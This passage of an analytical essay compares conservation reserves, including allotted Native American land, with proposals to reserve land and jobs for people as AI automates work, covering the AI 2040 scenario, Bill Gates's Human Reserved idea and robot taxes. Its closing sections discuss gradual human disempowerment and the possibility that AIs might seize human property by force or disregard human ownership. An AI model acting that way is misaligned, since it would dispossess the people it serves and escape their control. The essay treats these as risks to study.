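Agents might have given full title to the keenest farmers, whose heirs also farmed more. The year of each plot's allotment provides a way to test this. Children born after a reservation's first round of allotment received their plots later, and each year of delay lowered the chance of full title by 1.8 percentage points. A birth date a century ago should have little direct effect on land use today. This method gave an even larger estimate of the benefit from full title, although the estimate had to be adjusted because the later plots were on slightly worse land.

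By one rough estimate, full title would add between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre. Access to credit explains part of the effect, because owners can't use trust land as security for a loan. The gap between saleable and trust plots widened where more banks opened near a reservation. Many Native Americans live in mobile homes partly because a lender can repossess a mobile home but not a house on trust land.

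But more crops do not necessarily mean more income for Native Americans. The title records show when a plot became saleable but not who bought it later, so some of the productive farms probably belong to outsiders. A 2017 farm census of 75 reservations found that Native Americans received only 13 percent of the farm revenue. The study shows that restrictions made land less productive, but it does not estimate the value of keeping a territory together.

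Dippel and colleagues also found that land tribes own in common was used more heavily than individual trust plots but less heavily than saleable ones. They do not claim that ownership caused these differences, since tribal land tends to be steeper and less fertile. But the result suggests that the worst arrangement may be individual ownership without the right to transfer the land.

Leonard, Parker and Anderson (2020) argue in *Land quality, land rights, and indigenous poverty* that productive land attracted colonization, which disrupted Indigenous institutions. In an earlier draft (2017), they found that reservations with little prime farmland had higher incomes between 1970 and 2010 than those with more. But across American counties, better land went with higher incomes. They attribute the difference to how the government privatized reservation land. That is plausible, since settlers had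 the most reason to break up reservations with the best soil, but reservations differ in many other ways that could affect income.

### Plots with hundreds of owners

When the owner of an ordinary farm dies, the heirs can sell it and split the money, or one of them can take out a mortgage and buy out the rest. On trust land neither was normally possible. Each heir instead received an undivided share, which means a claim on the whole plot rather than a piece of it. If each owner leaves h heirs, then after g rounds of inheritance a plot has

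hᵍ

owners. With three heirs each, one owner becomes 243 after five rounds.

Such fractionated ownership can make a plot nearly worthless to its owners. By 1987 a 40-acre plot on the Lake Traverse reservation had 439 owners. A third of them received less than five cents a year in rent, and the largest shareholder received $82.85. This plot is an extreme case, since the average trust plot has about 13 owners. But the Interior Department reports that 64 percent of fractionated plots produced no income for their individual owners' trust accounts in fiscal year 2022.

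In Indonesia, a logging company could enter a forest with the consent of one district. On a fractionated plot, anyone who wants to build or farm may need the agreement of dozens of people, some of whom nobody can find. This makes it hard for outsiders to take over the land, but just as hard for an owner to build a house on it.

### Buying back the pieces

In 1983 Congress tried to transfer the smallest shares to tribes when their owners died. The Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that this took property without compensation, and later struck down an amended version. Constitutional protection of individual property, which might have helped tribes keep their land, made it harder to put the land back together.

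The government could still buy shares of land from willing owners. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet Nation, and four others sued the government for mismanaging income from trust land. A 2009 settlement provided $1.9 billion, most of it to buy these shares and place them in trust for tribes. The Interior Department ran the purchase program from 2012 to 2022.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
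| Offers | $4.3 billion to 163,763 owners |
| Payments | $1.69 billion to more than 123,000 people |
| Shares bought | 1.07 million |
| Land those shares add up to | 2.97 million acres |
| Plots that came fully into tribal ownership | 1,916 |
| Places reached | 53 of about 150 |

Few plots became entirely tribally owned, but the number in which a tribe held a majority share more than doubled. A majority share makes land easier to lease, so counting only the entirely tribally owned plots understates what the program achieved.

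The purchases did not stop ownership from dividing further. The department began with about 2.9 million shares that it could buy and bought more than a million, but it ended with 2.4 million, apparently because inheritance had created over half a million new ones in the meantime. *Land consolidation back on the agenda for Indian Country* (2024) quotes a senior official warning that, without further spending, fractionation would pass its old level by 2038 and land would leave trust in the process.

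In 2009 the department estimated that a full solution would cost $6 billion to $8 billion. For 2024 it requested $30.5 million. At the program's average price of $570 an acre, that would buy at most 54,000 acres a year, compared with about 300,000 a year during the buy-back. Harriet Hageman, a Republican who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, objected that more money would achieve little without changes to inheritance rules. The half-million new shares support her point, although changing those rules alone would not reunite plots that already have hundreds of owners.

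Trust land also depends on the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which appraises the land, regulates leases and settles owners' estates. The bureau was already short of staff before it lost 11 percent of its workforce in 2025, according to a government audit cited by the magazine Choices.

### Selling within the community

Dippel and colleagues think either full title or a return to tribal ownership would be better than leaving plots in individual trust. Full title would probably raise land values most, while tribal ownership would better protect the territory. They argue that each tribe should choose.

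Mexico tried a more gradual approach. A 1992 reform at first let farmers on communal land sell or lease their plots only to other members of the community. Farmers who used the land productively could later gain the right to sell to outsiders. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reports that the reform led to larger, more efficient farms and made people better off overall.

A community that wanted to keep its territory could stop at the first stage. In the earlier example, a family that wanted to leave might get $1,100 from a neighbor instead of $1,500 from an outsider. The plot would stay in the community, and one buyer could combine several small farms. The family would lose $400, far less than the Yanomami lose because their territory can't be sold at any price. Families in the community would still find it harder to borrow than owners with full title, because a bank that seized a plot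 could sell it only to the neighbors.

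## Proposals to keep land and work for people

In the summer of 2026, two proposals appeared for reserving land or jobs for people once machines can do most of the world's work. AI 2040, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, confines robot industry to special zones and leaves about 99 percent of the world as historic and nature preserves. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, would instead reserve certain jobs. Both proposals are clearer about what to keep than about who would defend it. A few laws and union contracts already bar machines from particular work, but their loopholes show that such rules are hard to write.

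### The three territories of AI 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announces the full scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction." In it, the US and China agree to slow AI research so that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Meanwhile, AIs about as good as top human experts run an economy that grows extremely fast. By 2036 the world has three kinds of territory, according to a passage quoted in *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a critique posted on the discussion site LessWrong.

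| Territory | What is there |
|---|---|
| Industrial special economic zones | Giant strip mines and city-sized factories full of robots, with no people |
| Arcologies | Tall complexes of homes and shops surrounded by nature, near beaches and cities but far enough away to avoid their zoning rules |
| Historic and nature preserves | Everything else, about 99 percent of the world, including Yosemite, Paris and New York, which look much as they did in 2025 but have more tourists |

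The scenario's 99 percent and the 18.4 percent of land under conservation today measure different things, although the critic compares them and calls the 99 percent a sudden triumph. The 99 percent includes Paris, which is not a protected area and counts as a preserve in the scenario mainly because nobody has rebuilt it.

The zones are mainly a security measure, not a way to preserve scenery. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that unequal growth could start an arms race. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, after ten years the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than at the start. Somebody could also use new medical technology to make biological weapons. The countries therefore agree to keep AI-assisted growth inside zones that all of them monitor.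 Alexander calls it a "bonus" that nobody gets a giant factory in their backyard.

The preserves would thus be a side effect of arms control. Their boundaries could be strong, since two rival powers would have military reasons to watch where factories go. Military ranges already shelter wildlife similarly. But if the rivals came to trust each other, or the deal collapsed, the reason for confining industry would disappear and the preserves would need other protection.

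In the 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark imagined an Earth divided into machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones that ban machines as intelligent as people. The arrangement depends on property rights, and Tegmark questioned whether it would last, since machines far more capable than people might have little reason to respect what people own.

### Who would govern the preserves

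Under AI 2040, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what it was doing, and there would be no world government (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project). The agreement would begin with the US and China and later include every country with a major AI program or an important part of the chip supply chain.

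Verification would not necessarily stop a government from opening its own preserves. If a government approved a copper mine in a protected valley, foreign inspectors could report it, but the plan's strongest sanction is meant for a breakdown of the deal. In that case, the plan calls for destroying the data centers built under the deal so that nobody can use them to race ahead. Few governments would believe that data centers would be destroyed over a single mine.

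*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has detailed proposals for tracking computing power but no real procedures for making decisions. The scenario's creators replied that they had debated adding more structure and preferred to let countries handle problems case by case. That may suit research rules, which have to keep up with the technology, but it suits land less well because people who buy a house or restore a forest need to know that the boundary won't move.

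Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, has the opposite worry, that the plan gives governments too much power. Krier argues that the plan's monitoring would detect countries that break the deal but do little to stop officials from abusing their new powers. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project denies proposing a central planner and points out that the American government can already force AI companies to do a great deal. It calls the plan polycentric, meaning that power is spread across many companies and countries, and says the evidence behind research bans would be open to the public.

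The plan divides power between countries, but within each country the government that enforces the limits on industry would also collect money from it. The scenario caps the number of robots and charges for permits, and the proceeds support a "citizen's dividend" for every American. Voters would therefore have a financial reason to want more industry, though they might not care much if they were already rich, and an international cap would limit what they could vote for. Still, neither the government nor the public would be neutral about protecting the preserves.

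The scenario's creators put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. They have also estimated about a 50 percent chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040. Together these figures imply a 2.5 to 10 percent chance that countries make the deal and it holds until then.

In 2040, according to Alexander, governments give AIs the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while people continue to run everyday policy. From then on, the preserves would survive only if the AIs cared about them or obeyed people who did. The plan delays this step until researchers are very sure that the AIs are trustworthy. Even so, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent.

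### Who pays and who has to move

The LessWrong critic considers two ways so much of the world might become a preserve. People could drift into arcologies because these are the cheapest places to live on a dividend, leaving other places empty. But empty buildings rot, and parks such as Yosemite need people to repair paths and manage wildlife. Or governments could negotiate over what to preserve. They would have to decide whose neighborhood becomes a warehouse, and the critic knows of no organization that could manage this. If the choice were left to the market, the richest communities would probably be the ones to survive intact.

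Money should not be the obstacle on the scenario's own numbers. Accounts of the dividend differ, but all put it at $1 million or more per American in 2035, or about $340 trillion a year. The highest estimate of what an African lion reserve needs is $2,030 per square kilometer. Spending that much on 99 percent of the world's land would cost about $300 billion, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the dividend. Paris costs far more to look after than savanna, and Krier thinks the growth forecasts are much too high. But even if the dividend were a hundredth of the forecast, $300 billion would be less than a tenth of it.

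The critic also doubts that AI could do the work, because much of the knowledge involved is local and has never been digitized. Some communities would refuse to share it with outsiders. One reader answered that the solution is "more AI," and that if AI can't handle conservation, the problem is probably not yet urgent. This is a plausible answer about the practical work of conservation, but it doesn't settle who has the right to stay on the land.

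Some people will not want to leave land that industry needs. In the scenario, a relative of the reader receives a huge payment for giving up land in an industrial zone, and the critic asks what happens to owners who refuse. If a zone needs n plots and each owner independently has a chance h of refusing any price, the chance that all of them sell is

(1 − h)ⁿ

If the owners of 1,000 plots each had an independent 1 percent chance of refusing to sell, the chance that all of them would sell is about 1 in 23,000. Large zones would therefore need almost empty land, layouts that work around owners who refuse, or a government willing to force people to sell. A government with that power could use it again to expand the zone.

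Another commenter suggested that zoning already turns most inhabited places into preserves, at least compared with the new zones, where building is faster. The critic replied that the scenario relies on strong property rights to protect people but puts its arcologies where planning law can't block them. Exempting one profitable development makes the next exemption easier to request.

### How much land AI industry would need

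The strongest argument that the preserves could last is that AI may not need much land. A reader of the critique estimated that early superintelligence would use at most 1 percent of the planet's surface, and probably between 0.0001 and 0.1 percent. The same reader pointed out that people use land mostly for farming, much of which could move indoors with enough cheap power and labor.

One percent of the Earth's surface is 5.1 million square kilometers, more than half the area of the United States. If all of it were on land, it would take up 3.4 percent of the planet's land area. At the low end of the reader's range, AI industry would need about 510 square kilometers, which is smaller than many cities.

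Fast growth would quickly use up that margin. AI 2040 caps national economic growth at one doubling a year. If industrial land grew at the same rate, the number of years before it rose from a share a of the Earth's surface to a share b would be

log₂(b/a)

If industrial output and the land it uses both doubled every year, industry's share of land would grow from 0.0001 percent to 1 percent in about 13 years, and from 0.1 percent to 1 percent in just over three. Industry could grow without taking more land if output per square kilometer also doubled every year. More realistically, if the land needed per unit of output fell by 30 percent a year, industrial land would still grow by 40 percent a year, and the increase from 0.0001 percent to 1 percent would take 27 years.

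The scenario's answer is that most of the robot economy moves into space. The critic calls this optimistic because physical goods and services still have to reach people on Earth. The move would also have to come soon enough, since factories that leave for orbit in 2045 would not save a preserve that industry destroyed in 2037.

The estimate also concerns total area, while the reader accepts that minerals and energy could become scarce. A mining company can't replace a copper deposit with an equal area of desert. Even if AI industry needed less than 1 percent of the surface, some of the resources it needed could lie under a city or a national park. The reader also says the estimate applies only while humans still make the decisions.

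### Gates's Human Reserved

In AI 2040, people keep most of the land, but only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Bill Gates wants to avoid losing so many jobs. In an essay published on August 26, 2026, and described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he predicted that societies will "set aside certain things for only people to do," a domain he calls Human Reserved.

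Bill Gates himself compares human-reserved jobs to conservation. HRD's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work* quotes him as saying that the phrase "makes me think of nature reserves," where people could build but choose not to. In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, he gives childcare and jury service as examples of tasks better suited to humans.

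In *Guest essay*, a shortened version of the piece, Gates gives two kinds of reason for reserving work for people. One is economic, since a 55-year-old who has spent a career in construction can't simply move to a job in elder care and expect to find it fulfilling. The other is that some acts, such as telling a patient that a disease is incurable, should come from a person even if a machine could perform them.

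These reasons lead to different rules. Gates told Axios that some jobs might belong to humans forever, while others would get temporary protection for workers who realistically can't change careers. To stay temporary, a rule has to protect current workers rather than the occupation. Suppose an industry employs 100,000 people, spread evenly across ages 25 to 64. A rule that protects everyone who is now 55 or older covers 25,000 of them and ends within about ten years, as they retire. If employers can keep hiring young people into protected posts, there will always be workers near the end of their careers, and the rule will never end.

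Whether protection lasts depends on what later governments want. Gates expects the work reserved for people to change over time and to differ between countries. The National (2026) reports his view that some countries may reserve elder care for people, while Japan may welcome robots.

Gates has also tried to calculate how many jobs could be saved. He told Axios that in "a very extreme form," 40 percent might be reserved at first, and that he could not get the figure any higher. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so that would be about 64 million jobs. That is more than twice the number of people still working in AI 2040, where 8 percent of Americans, or fewer than 30 million people, have jobs. It would still leave about 96 million current jobs unprotected.

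Some of the 64 million could disappear too. In education and health care, Gates would keep a human in charge who uses AI to do more, rather than ban AI completely. If AI lets each teacher handle three times as many students and demand for teaching grows by half, schools need only half as many teachers, even though all of them are human. To preserve the number of jobs, a rule would also have to limit how many students or patients one person may serve, which would give up much of the benefit of AI.

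Axios raises another difficulty, competition from abroad. A country that reserves childcare faces little competition from foreign robots, because parents need the care nearby. If a country reserves accounting, its businesses may send their books to a foreign firm that uses AI. The country could forbid this, but its manufacturers would still compete against foreign companies that pay less for accounting. Human Reserved is therefore easiest to defend in services that people receive in person, and in public roles such as jury duty, where governments choose who does the work.

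The proposal may attract political support. Fortune (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 71 percent of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024. But people who fear losing their jobs to machines can still prefer cheaper machine-made products when they shop.

### Taxing robots and tokens

Gates would support reserved work with taxes on robots and on AI tokens, the small chunks of text or other data that AI models process. He argues that the American tax system favors machines, because employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually write off a robot immediately. Employers can also deduct wages immediately, so the write-off mostly makes the tax treatment of robots and workers equal, and the payroll tax is the clearer advantage for machines.

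That advantage is small compared with the savings from automation. Let w be the hourly wage, t the employer's payroll tax rate, r the hourly cost of a robot and x the tax on it. If the robot does as much in an hour as k workers, keeping the workers is cheaper when

k × w × (1 + t) < r + x

Gates mentions a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. With the usual American payroll tax of 7.65 percent, the worker costs the employer $21.53 an hour. Abolishing that tax would save $1.53, but the robot would still be half the price. If the payroll tax stays, a robot tax would have to exceed $11.53 an hour to save the job when the two work equally fast, or $33.06 when the robot works twice as fast.

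Gates claims only that a robot tax would slow the loss of jobs "a little" and raise money for retraining and a stronger safety net. A tax high enough to save a particular job would raise no money from the robot that would have done it, so these aims partly conflict. He also wants to exempt uses such as making medicine and education cheaper, which would give companies a reason to describe their own robots as medical or educational.

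An outright ban avoids having to set the right tax but hides the cost in higher prices. If all 64 million reserved jobs had the same hourly gap of $11.53 and took 1,800 hours a year, the extra cost would be about $1.3 trillion a year, or roughly 4 percent of today's American economy. Gates accepts some inefficiency to keep people employed, and a much richer economy could afford this amount. But as robots improved, the gap would widen and breaking the ban would become more profitable.

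AI 2040 limits the number of robots directly. Its American cap for 2032 is 80 million, and each robot needs a permit that costs about $200,000. Spread over 40,000 hours of work, the permit adds $5 an hour, too little to save the job in Gates's example. The cap doesn't protect much work either, because 80 million robots running 8,000 hours a year each would work more than twice as many hours as all American workers do now. But unlike a tax, the cap prevents the number of robots from growing simply because they become cheaper.

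### Work already reserved

In August 2025, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public or advertise it. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. AI may propose a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

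The law is close to what Gates proposes for mental health care, where a person is in charge and AI assists. It has the same weakness, since it does not say how carefully a therapist must review a plan or how many clients one therapist may have. It also exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. The ban may therefore not cover a general chatbot that nobody markets as a therapist, even if many people use it as one.

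The state can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. How well this deters companies depends on what counts as one violation. An app with 10,000 users in Illinois who each pay $20 a month would earn $2.4 million a year there. One fine would be a minor expense, but a fine for every user could reach $100 million.

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have protected their work by contract. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, held a three-day strike in October 2024, partly over automation, and members ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those that operate without human involvement, but lets employers introduce semi-automated equipment if they meet staffing conditions. These conditions matter more than the ban, because the ban alone would let employers have one person supervise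 several cranes.

The previous contract had a similar ban, and the two sides disagreed about whether an employer had broken it. In June 2024 the union called off negotiations, alleging that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate to process trucks without union labor. Dockworkers could spot the gate because they worked beside it, and could threaten to strike. Nobody is in a similar position when a person confides in a chatbot at home, and that person may not want anyone to interfere.

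But the dockworkers' protection lasts only until September 2030, when they will have to bargain for it again. Gates expects robots to start competing by the end of the decade for some physical jobs, such as those in construction and hospitality. By then employers may gain more from automating and have less reason to fear a strike.

### States and the federal government

The federal government can also override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The Senate removed that provision in July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome could also lose some federal broadband funding.

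Supporters of a single national standard argue that companies can't reasonably follow 50 different sets of rules. Opponents reply that blocking state laws before Congress has written a national one would leave people with no protection. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the Illinois act stands unless Congress overrides it, a court strikes it down or the state gives in to financial pressure. The dockworkers' contract is at less risk because a ban on state AI laws would not apply to an agreement between a union and employers.

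Gates wants national leaders to deal with AI as a whole instead of dividing it among "multiple bureaucratic fiefdoms." GeekWire reports that he also wants new national and international bodies. A national list of reserved jobs would stop companies from moving work to the most permissive state, but it would also let one Congress open every job on the list to AI at once. Under state laws, a therapist in Illinois could keep a protected job even if every other state allowed AI to replace therapists.

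## Which conservation findings carry over to human enclaves

Two findings from the six cases carry over well to land or work kept for people. A boundary is weak when an outsider can choose whichever of several authorities is most willing to open it. It is stronger when those who control it would lose more than they would gain by opening it. Findings about the cost of enforcement carry over less well, because people can vote and own property, and because AI might do much of the guarding.

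| Case | Who could open the land | Who paid to defend it | Who gained from its loss | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Any one of several districts | The forestry ministry and the districts | Loggers, sawmills and officials | Clearing rose as districts multiplied, after heavy losses under central rule |
| United States | Congress, or perhaps the president alone | Federal taxpayers | Mining, oil and logging companies | Yosemite lost a third of its area, and Bears Ears shrank twice |
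| Brazilian Amazon | The federal government, by not enforcing the law, and states in their own reserves | Mostly the federal government | Ranchers and gold miners | Clearing fell by over 70 percent, almost tripled, then fell again |
| African parks | Host governments, by ending or neglecting patrols | Governments and foreign donors | Poachers and ivory traders | Better-funded patrols slowed poaching, but some guards abused residents |
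| Community forests | The users, and the state above them | The users, with donors' help in Guatemala | Ranchers, loggers and sometimes the users | Some forests held very well, but the average effect was close to zero |
| American Indian reservations | Congress, and later any family with full title | The federal government, as trustee | Settlers and land speculators | About 90 million acres left Native hands |

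The cases differ in so many ways that the table alone can't show which arrangement works best. Comparisons within one country, such as Indonesian provinces before and after a district split, provide better evidence. None of the six cases had a neighbor whose economy doubled every year, or intruders far more capable than the guards.

### Land and work compared

An Indonesian logging company needed only one district's consent. Similarly, a company that wants to replace workers with AI needs only one jurisdiction's consent if the work can be done remotely, which is true of accounting but not childcare.

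Because industry can move, a country that keeps its valleys closed may lose factories, tax revenue and military strength to one that opens its own. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that limits on AI work much less well if only some countries adopt them. The most powerful economies could then be the ones where people have the least influence.

The American parks show that a reserve's opponents can lose many times and still win if one success does lasting damage, as a strip mine does. A lapse in a rule reserving a job for humans could also do lasting damage, even if a legislature later restored the rule, because too few people might still have the skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in human skills once automation looks likely, even before machines can do the work. If 5 percent of therapists left each year and nobody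 trained to replace them, a ten-year lapse would shrink the profession by about 40 percent. The remaining therapists would have to teach the next generation as well as see clients.

In Africa, small reserves cost more to guard because they have more border for their size. The AI 2040 scenario draws its boundaries around industry instead of around the preserves. If factories and mines used 1 percent of the world's land, in 100 circular zones, the borders would total about 43,000 kilometers, slightly more than the length of the equator. Rich countries could afford to watch that. But the gold miners who invaded Yanomami land flew to hidden airstrips deep inside it, and somebody could build a factory far from any zone, so inspectors would have to search the preserves as well as the borders.

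African parks also lost patrols when foreign donors stopped paying. If work reserved for humans relied on a robot tax, it would have a related weakness, because its money would come from the industry it was meant to hold back.

Villagers in the Himalaya looked after forests that gave them fodder and firewood. Dockworkers have a similar reason to watch for automated gates, but their customers pay more for human labor and gain nothing by reporting a robot. Work reserved for humans should therefore last longest where customers want a person anyway, as many patients might when they hear a grave diagnosis. Where customers would prefer a machine, the rule has to restrain buyers as well as sellers.

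The reservations lost land partly because individual families could sell plots that the whole tribe needed. People can't sell a job like a plot of land, but they can rent out the right to do it. Under the Illinois therapy law, a therapist who approved hundreds of AI treatment plans a day would in effect be renting out a license. Each therapist could profit individually, while everyone would bear the loss of human care and jobs. A limit on clients per therapist would work like Mexico's early restriction on selling communal land to outsiders. Therapists could still benefit from their licenses, but an outside company couldn't take them over.

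Raw comparisons of reserved and unreserved jobs could mislead, as they do for parks, because a job that robots can't yet do would survive without any rule. A better test would compare a reserved job with the same job in a neighboring state that had no such rule.

### One gatekeeper or ten

An invented example shows how much depends on the way authority is arranged. Suppose each gatekeeper has a 1 percent chance of giving way in any year, regardless of what the others do. A single gatekeeper then keeps the whole enclave for 50 years with probability

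0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61

Assume each of ten gatekeepers independently has a 1 percent chance of agreeing to open the enclave in any given year. If any one of them can open the whole enclave, all ten must hold out for it to survive, and the probability that it lasts 50 years falls to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 percent. If all ten must agree in the same year, the chance of losing the enclave in a given year is 0.01¹⁰, so it almost surely survives.

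If each of the ten gatekeepers controls only a tenth of the enclave, 61 percent of it survives on average, the same as under a single gatekeeper. The chance of losing everything falls from 39 percent to about 1 in 11,000, but the chance of keeping everything also falls, to 0.7 percent.

These results depend on the gatekeepers acting independently, but real gatekeepers often face the same prices, lobbyists and elections. The table shows what happens over 50 years if half of each gatekeeper's 1 percent risk comes from a shared shock that makes all ten give way at once. It also includes the extreme case in which all the risk is shared.

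| Arrangement and outcome | Independent risks | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper: enclave stays whole | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Ten, any of whom can open all of it: enclave stays whole | 0.7% | 6% | 61% |
| Ten who must all agree: enclave stays whole | Almost 100% | 78% | 61% |
| Ten with a tenth each: average share kept | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Ten with a tenth each: chance of losing everything | 1 in 11,000 | 22% | 39% |

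Shared pressure narrows the difference between having ten gatekeepers and having one, and eliminates it when all the risk is shared. It removes much of the safety that comes from requiring ten consents, but it also makes rival gatekeepers less dangerous, because they tend to fail in the same years rather than in different ones.

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect that the groups whose consent a rule needs will often face pressure from the same source. The economy, the state and culture influence one another, so a company that gains power in one can use it in the others. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. A robot manufacturer could similarly fund election campaigns, advertise to customers and offer a union a generous payment to accept automation. If a rule needed the consent of legislators, customers and workers,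 the same company would then be putting pressure on all three.

### A neighbor that keeps growing

The example also assumes that the yearly risk stays at 1 percent. If the risk doubled every decade, from 1 percent a year in the first to 16 percent in the fifth, a single gatekeeper's chance of lasting 50 years would fall from 61 percent to 4 percent.

The risk could rise because encroachment becomes more profitable as the economy grows. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more value is lost to a limit on AI, the greater the incentive to get around it, so they expect most such limits to be stopgaps. Fixed penalties would fail especially quickly. A gain that started at $400 and doubled every year would exceed a $5,000 fine in less than four years, after which the fine would not deter encroachment even if every offender were punished. Penalties would have to grow with the profit, for instance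 by letting the government confiscate whatever the offender built.

Conservation findings offer little guidance on an economy that doubles every year, which would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. Timber and gold prices have soared at times, but loggers and miners did not become a thousand times richer that quickly.

Growth would threaten the preserves less if industry needed little land, or if much of it moved into space. Most places would then be like remote parks, safe because nobody wanted the land. This is probably the best hope for ordinary countryside, but it would not protect reserved work, which robots could take over without using any more land.

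What AIs do in space could also affect Earth. A reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that AIs might surround the sun with solar collectors. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so AIs could leave a gap for it and lose almost no energy. The reader doubts that they would, comparing them to a billionaire who could easily spare a few dollars but does not give them to any particular stranger.

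### Votes, bargaining and capital

Unlike the animals in a reserve, people can vote, strike, sue and buy shares in the companies that want their land, so human enclaves should be easier to defend than reserves for as long as people keep those powers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose political influence slowly, without any AI seizing control, a process they call gradual disempowerment. For over a century, about 60 percent of American economic output has gone to pay for labor. Governments have had a reason to educate people and extend political rights because they needed their citizens' taxes, work and military service. If AI did most of the work, governments could fund themselves with taxes from AI companies, much as some oil-rich states depend on oil revenue and are less answerable to their people. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring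 what voters wanted.

They think sharing out the profits would not restore the balance, because citizens living on a state dividend would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Evidence from Indonesia supports this concern a little. Districts there with more oil and gas revenue came to have fewer candidates for district head, though that is much less serious than the end of democracy.

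The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that losing wages is different from losing wealth. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50 percent and give the money to humans. The critic expects power to concentrate in a few people, and thinks it much less likely that everyone would lose power. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control, and could ask truthful AI advisers for warnings.

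This is a good argument against the most extreme outcome, but it gives little reason to expect that an enclave meant for everyone would be protected. People also owned the conglomerates that logged Indonesia's forests under Suharto. A few very rich owners could keep the best land for themselves and open the rest to development.

Owning capital also might not be enough to keep influence. Kulveit and colleagues point to England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. If someone owns a share s of all wealth, and that person's wealth grows at rate r while total wealth grows at rate g, the share after t years is

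s × ((1 + r) / (1 + g))ᵗ

Suppose a community owns 10 percent of a country's wealth. If its holdings grow by 20 percent a year while total wealth doubles every year, after ten years the community is six times richer but owns only 0.06 percent. It can buy far more food and medicine, but it can no longer outbid its neighbors for land. An index fund that grew as fast as the whole economy would prevent this fall in the community's share if the owners reinvested nearly all the returns.

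Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the gradual disempowerment argument for a different omission. The argument describes many ways a loss of influence can lead to further losses, but almost no ways for people to notice and fight back. New technology has often provoked organized opposition, and Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most capable systems arrive. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, likewise responds that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

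The conservation cases partly support both sides. Mass protests in the Himalaya won back access to state forests, and a new Brazilian government removed most of the miners from Yanomami land. These reversals happened because people still had power over their governments. The Himalayan villagers could disrupt a colonial government that needed their cooperation, and Brazil's voters could replace a president who commanded human soldiers.

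Losing control for a time is therefore less serious than losing the means to regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so dependence on AI alone is not enough. An enclave could survive a bad government, as the Yanomami's territory did, if the legal claim and the ability to enforce it both outlasted that government.

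### Whether AIs would respect human property

Owning an enclave makes people safer only if others respect their ownership. That respect becomes uncertain if AIs control most of the economy and could take the land by force.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs basic legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts. An AI with something to lose would then do better by trading with people than by fighting them, because trade creates wealth and violence destroys it. Salib and Goldstein don't claim this would prevent every conflict.

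*The case for AI property rights*, an essay by the researcher Guive Assadi, extends the argument to a time when human labor is worthless. The other 49 American states could easily defeat Alaska and divide its roughly $1 trillion in wealth. According to Assadi, they refrain mainly because seizing one state's property would make everyone else's less secure, and the economy would suffer. AIs that owned property would have the same reason not to seize people's property.

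The strength of this argument depends on how much people own. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth and AIs own the rest. Taking everything from people would gain the AIs at most h. If the seizure shook confidence so badly that the AIs' own wealth lost a fraction δ of its value, they would profit when

h > δ × (1 − h)

If people owned half of all wealth, AIs would gain by seizing it unless doing so destroyed everything the AIs already had. If people owned 1 percent, the AIs would be deterred by a loss of slightly over 1 percent of their own wealth. On this reasoning, a small human enclave is safer than a large one.

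But δ could be close to zero if AIs treated human property as a separate category. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an article on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that they would treat it this way. We don't expect a farmer who takes a hen's eggs to rob the neighbors, and AIs could similarly respect one another's property without respecting ours. They might also inspect each other's minds to check who was trustworthy, which people cannot do.

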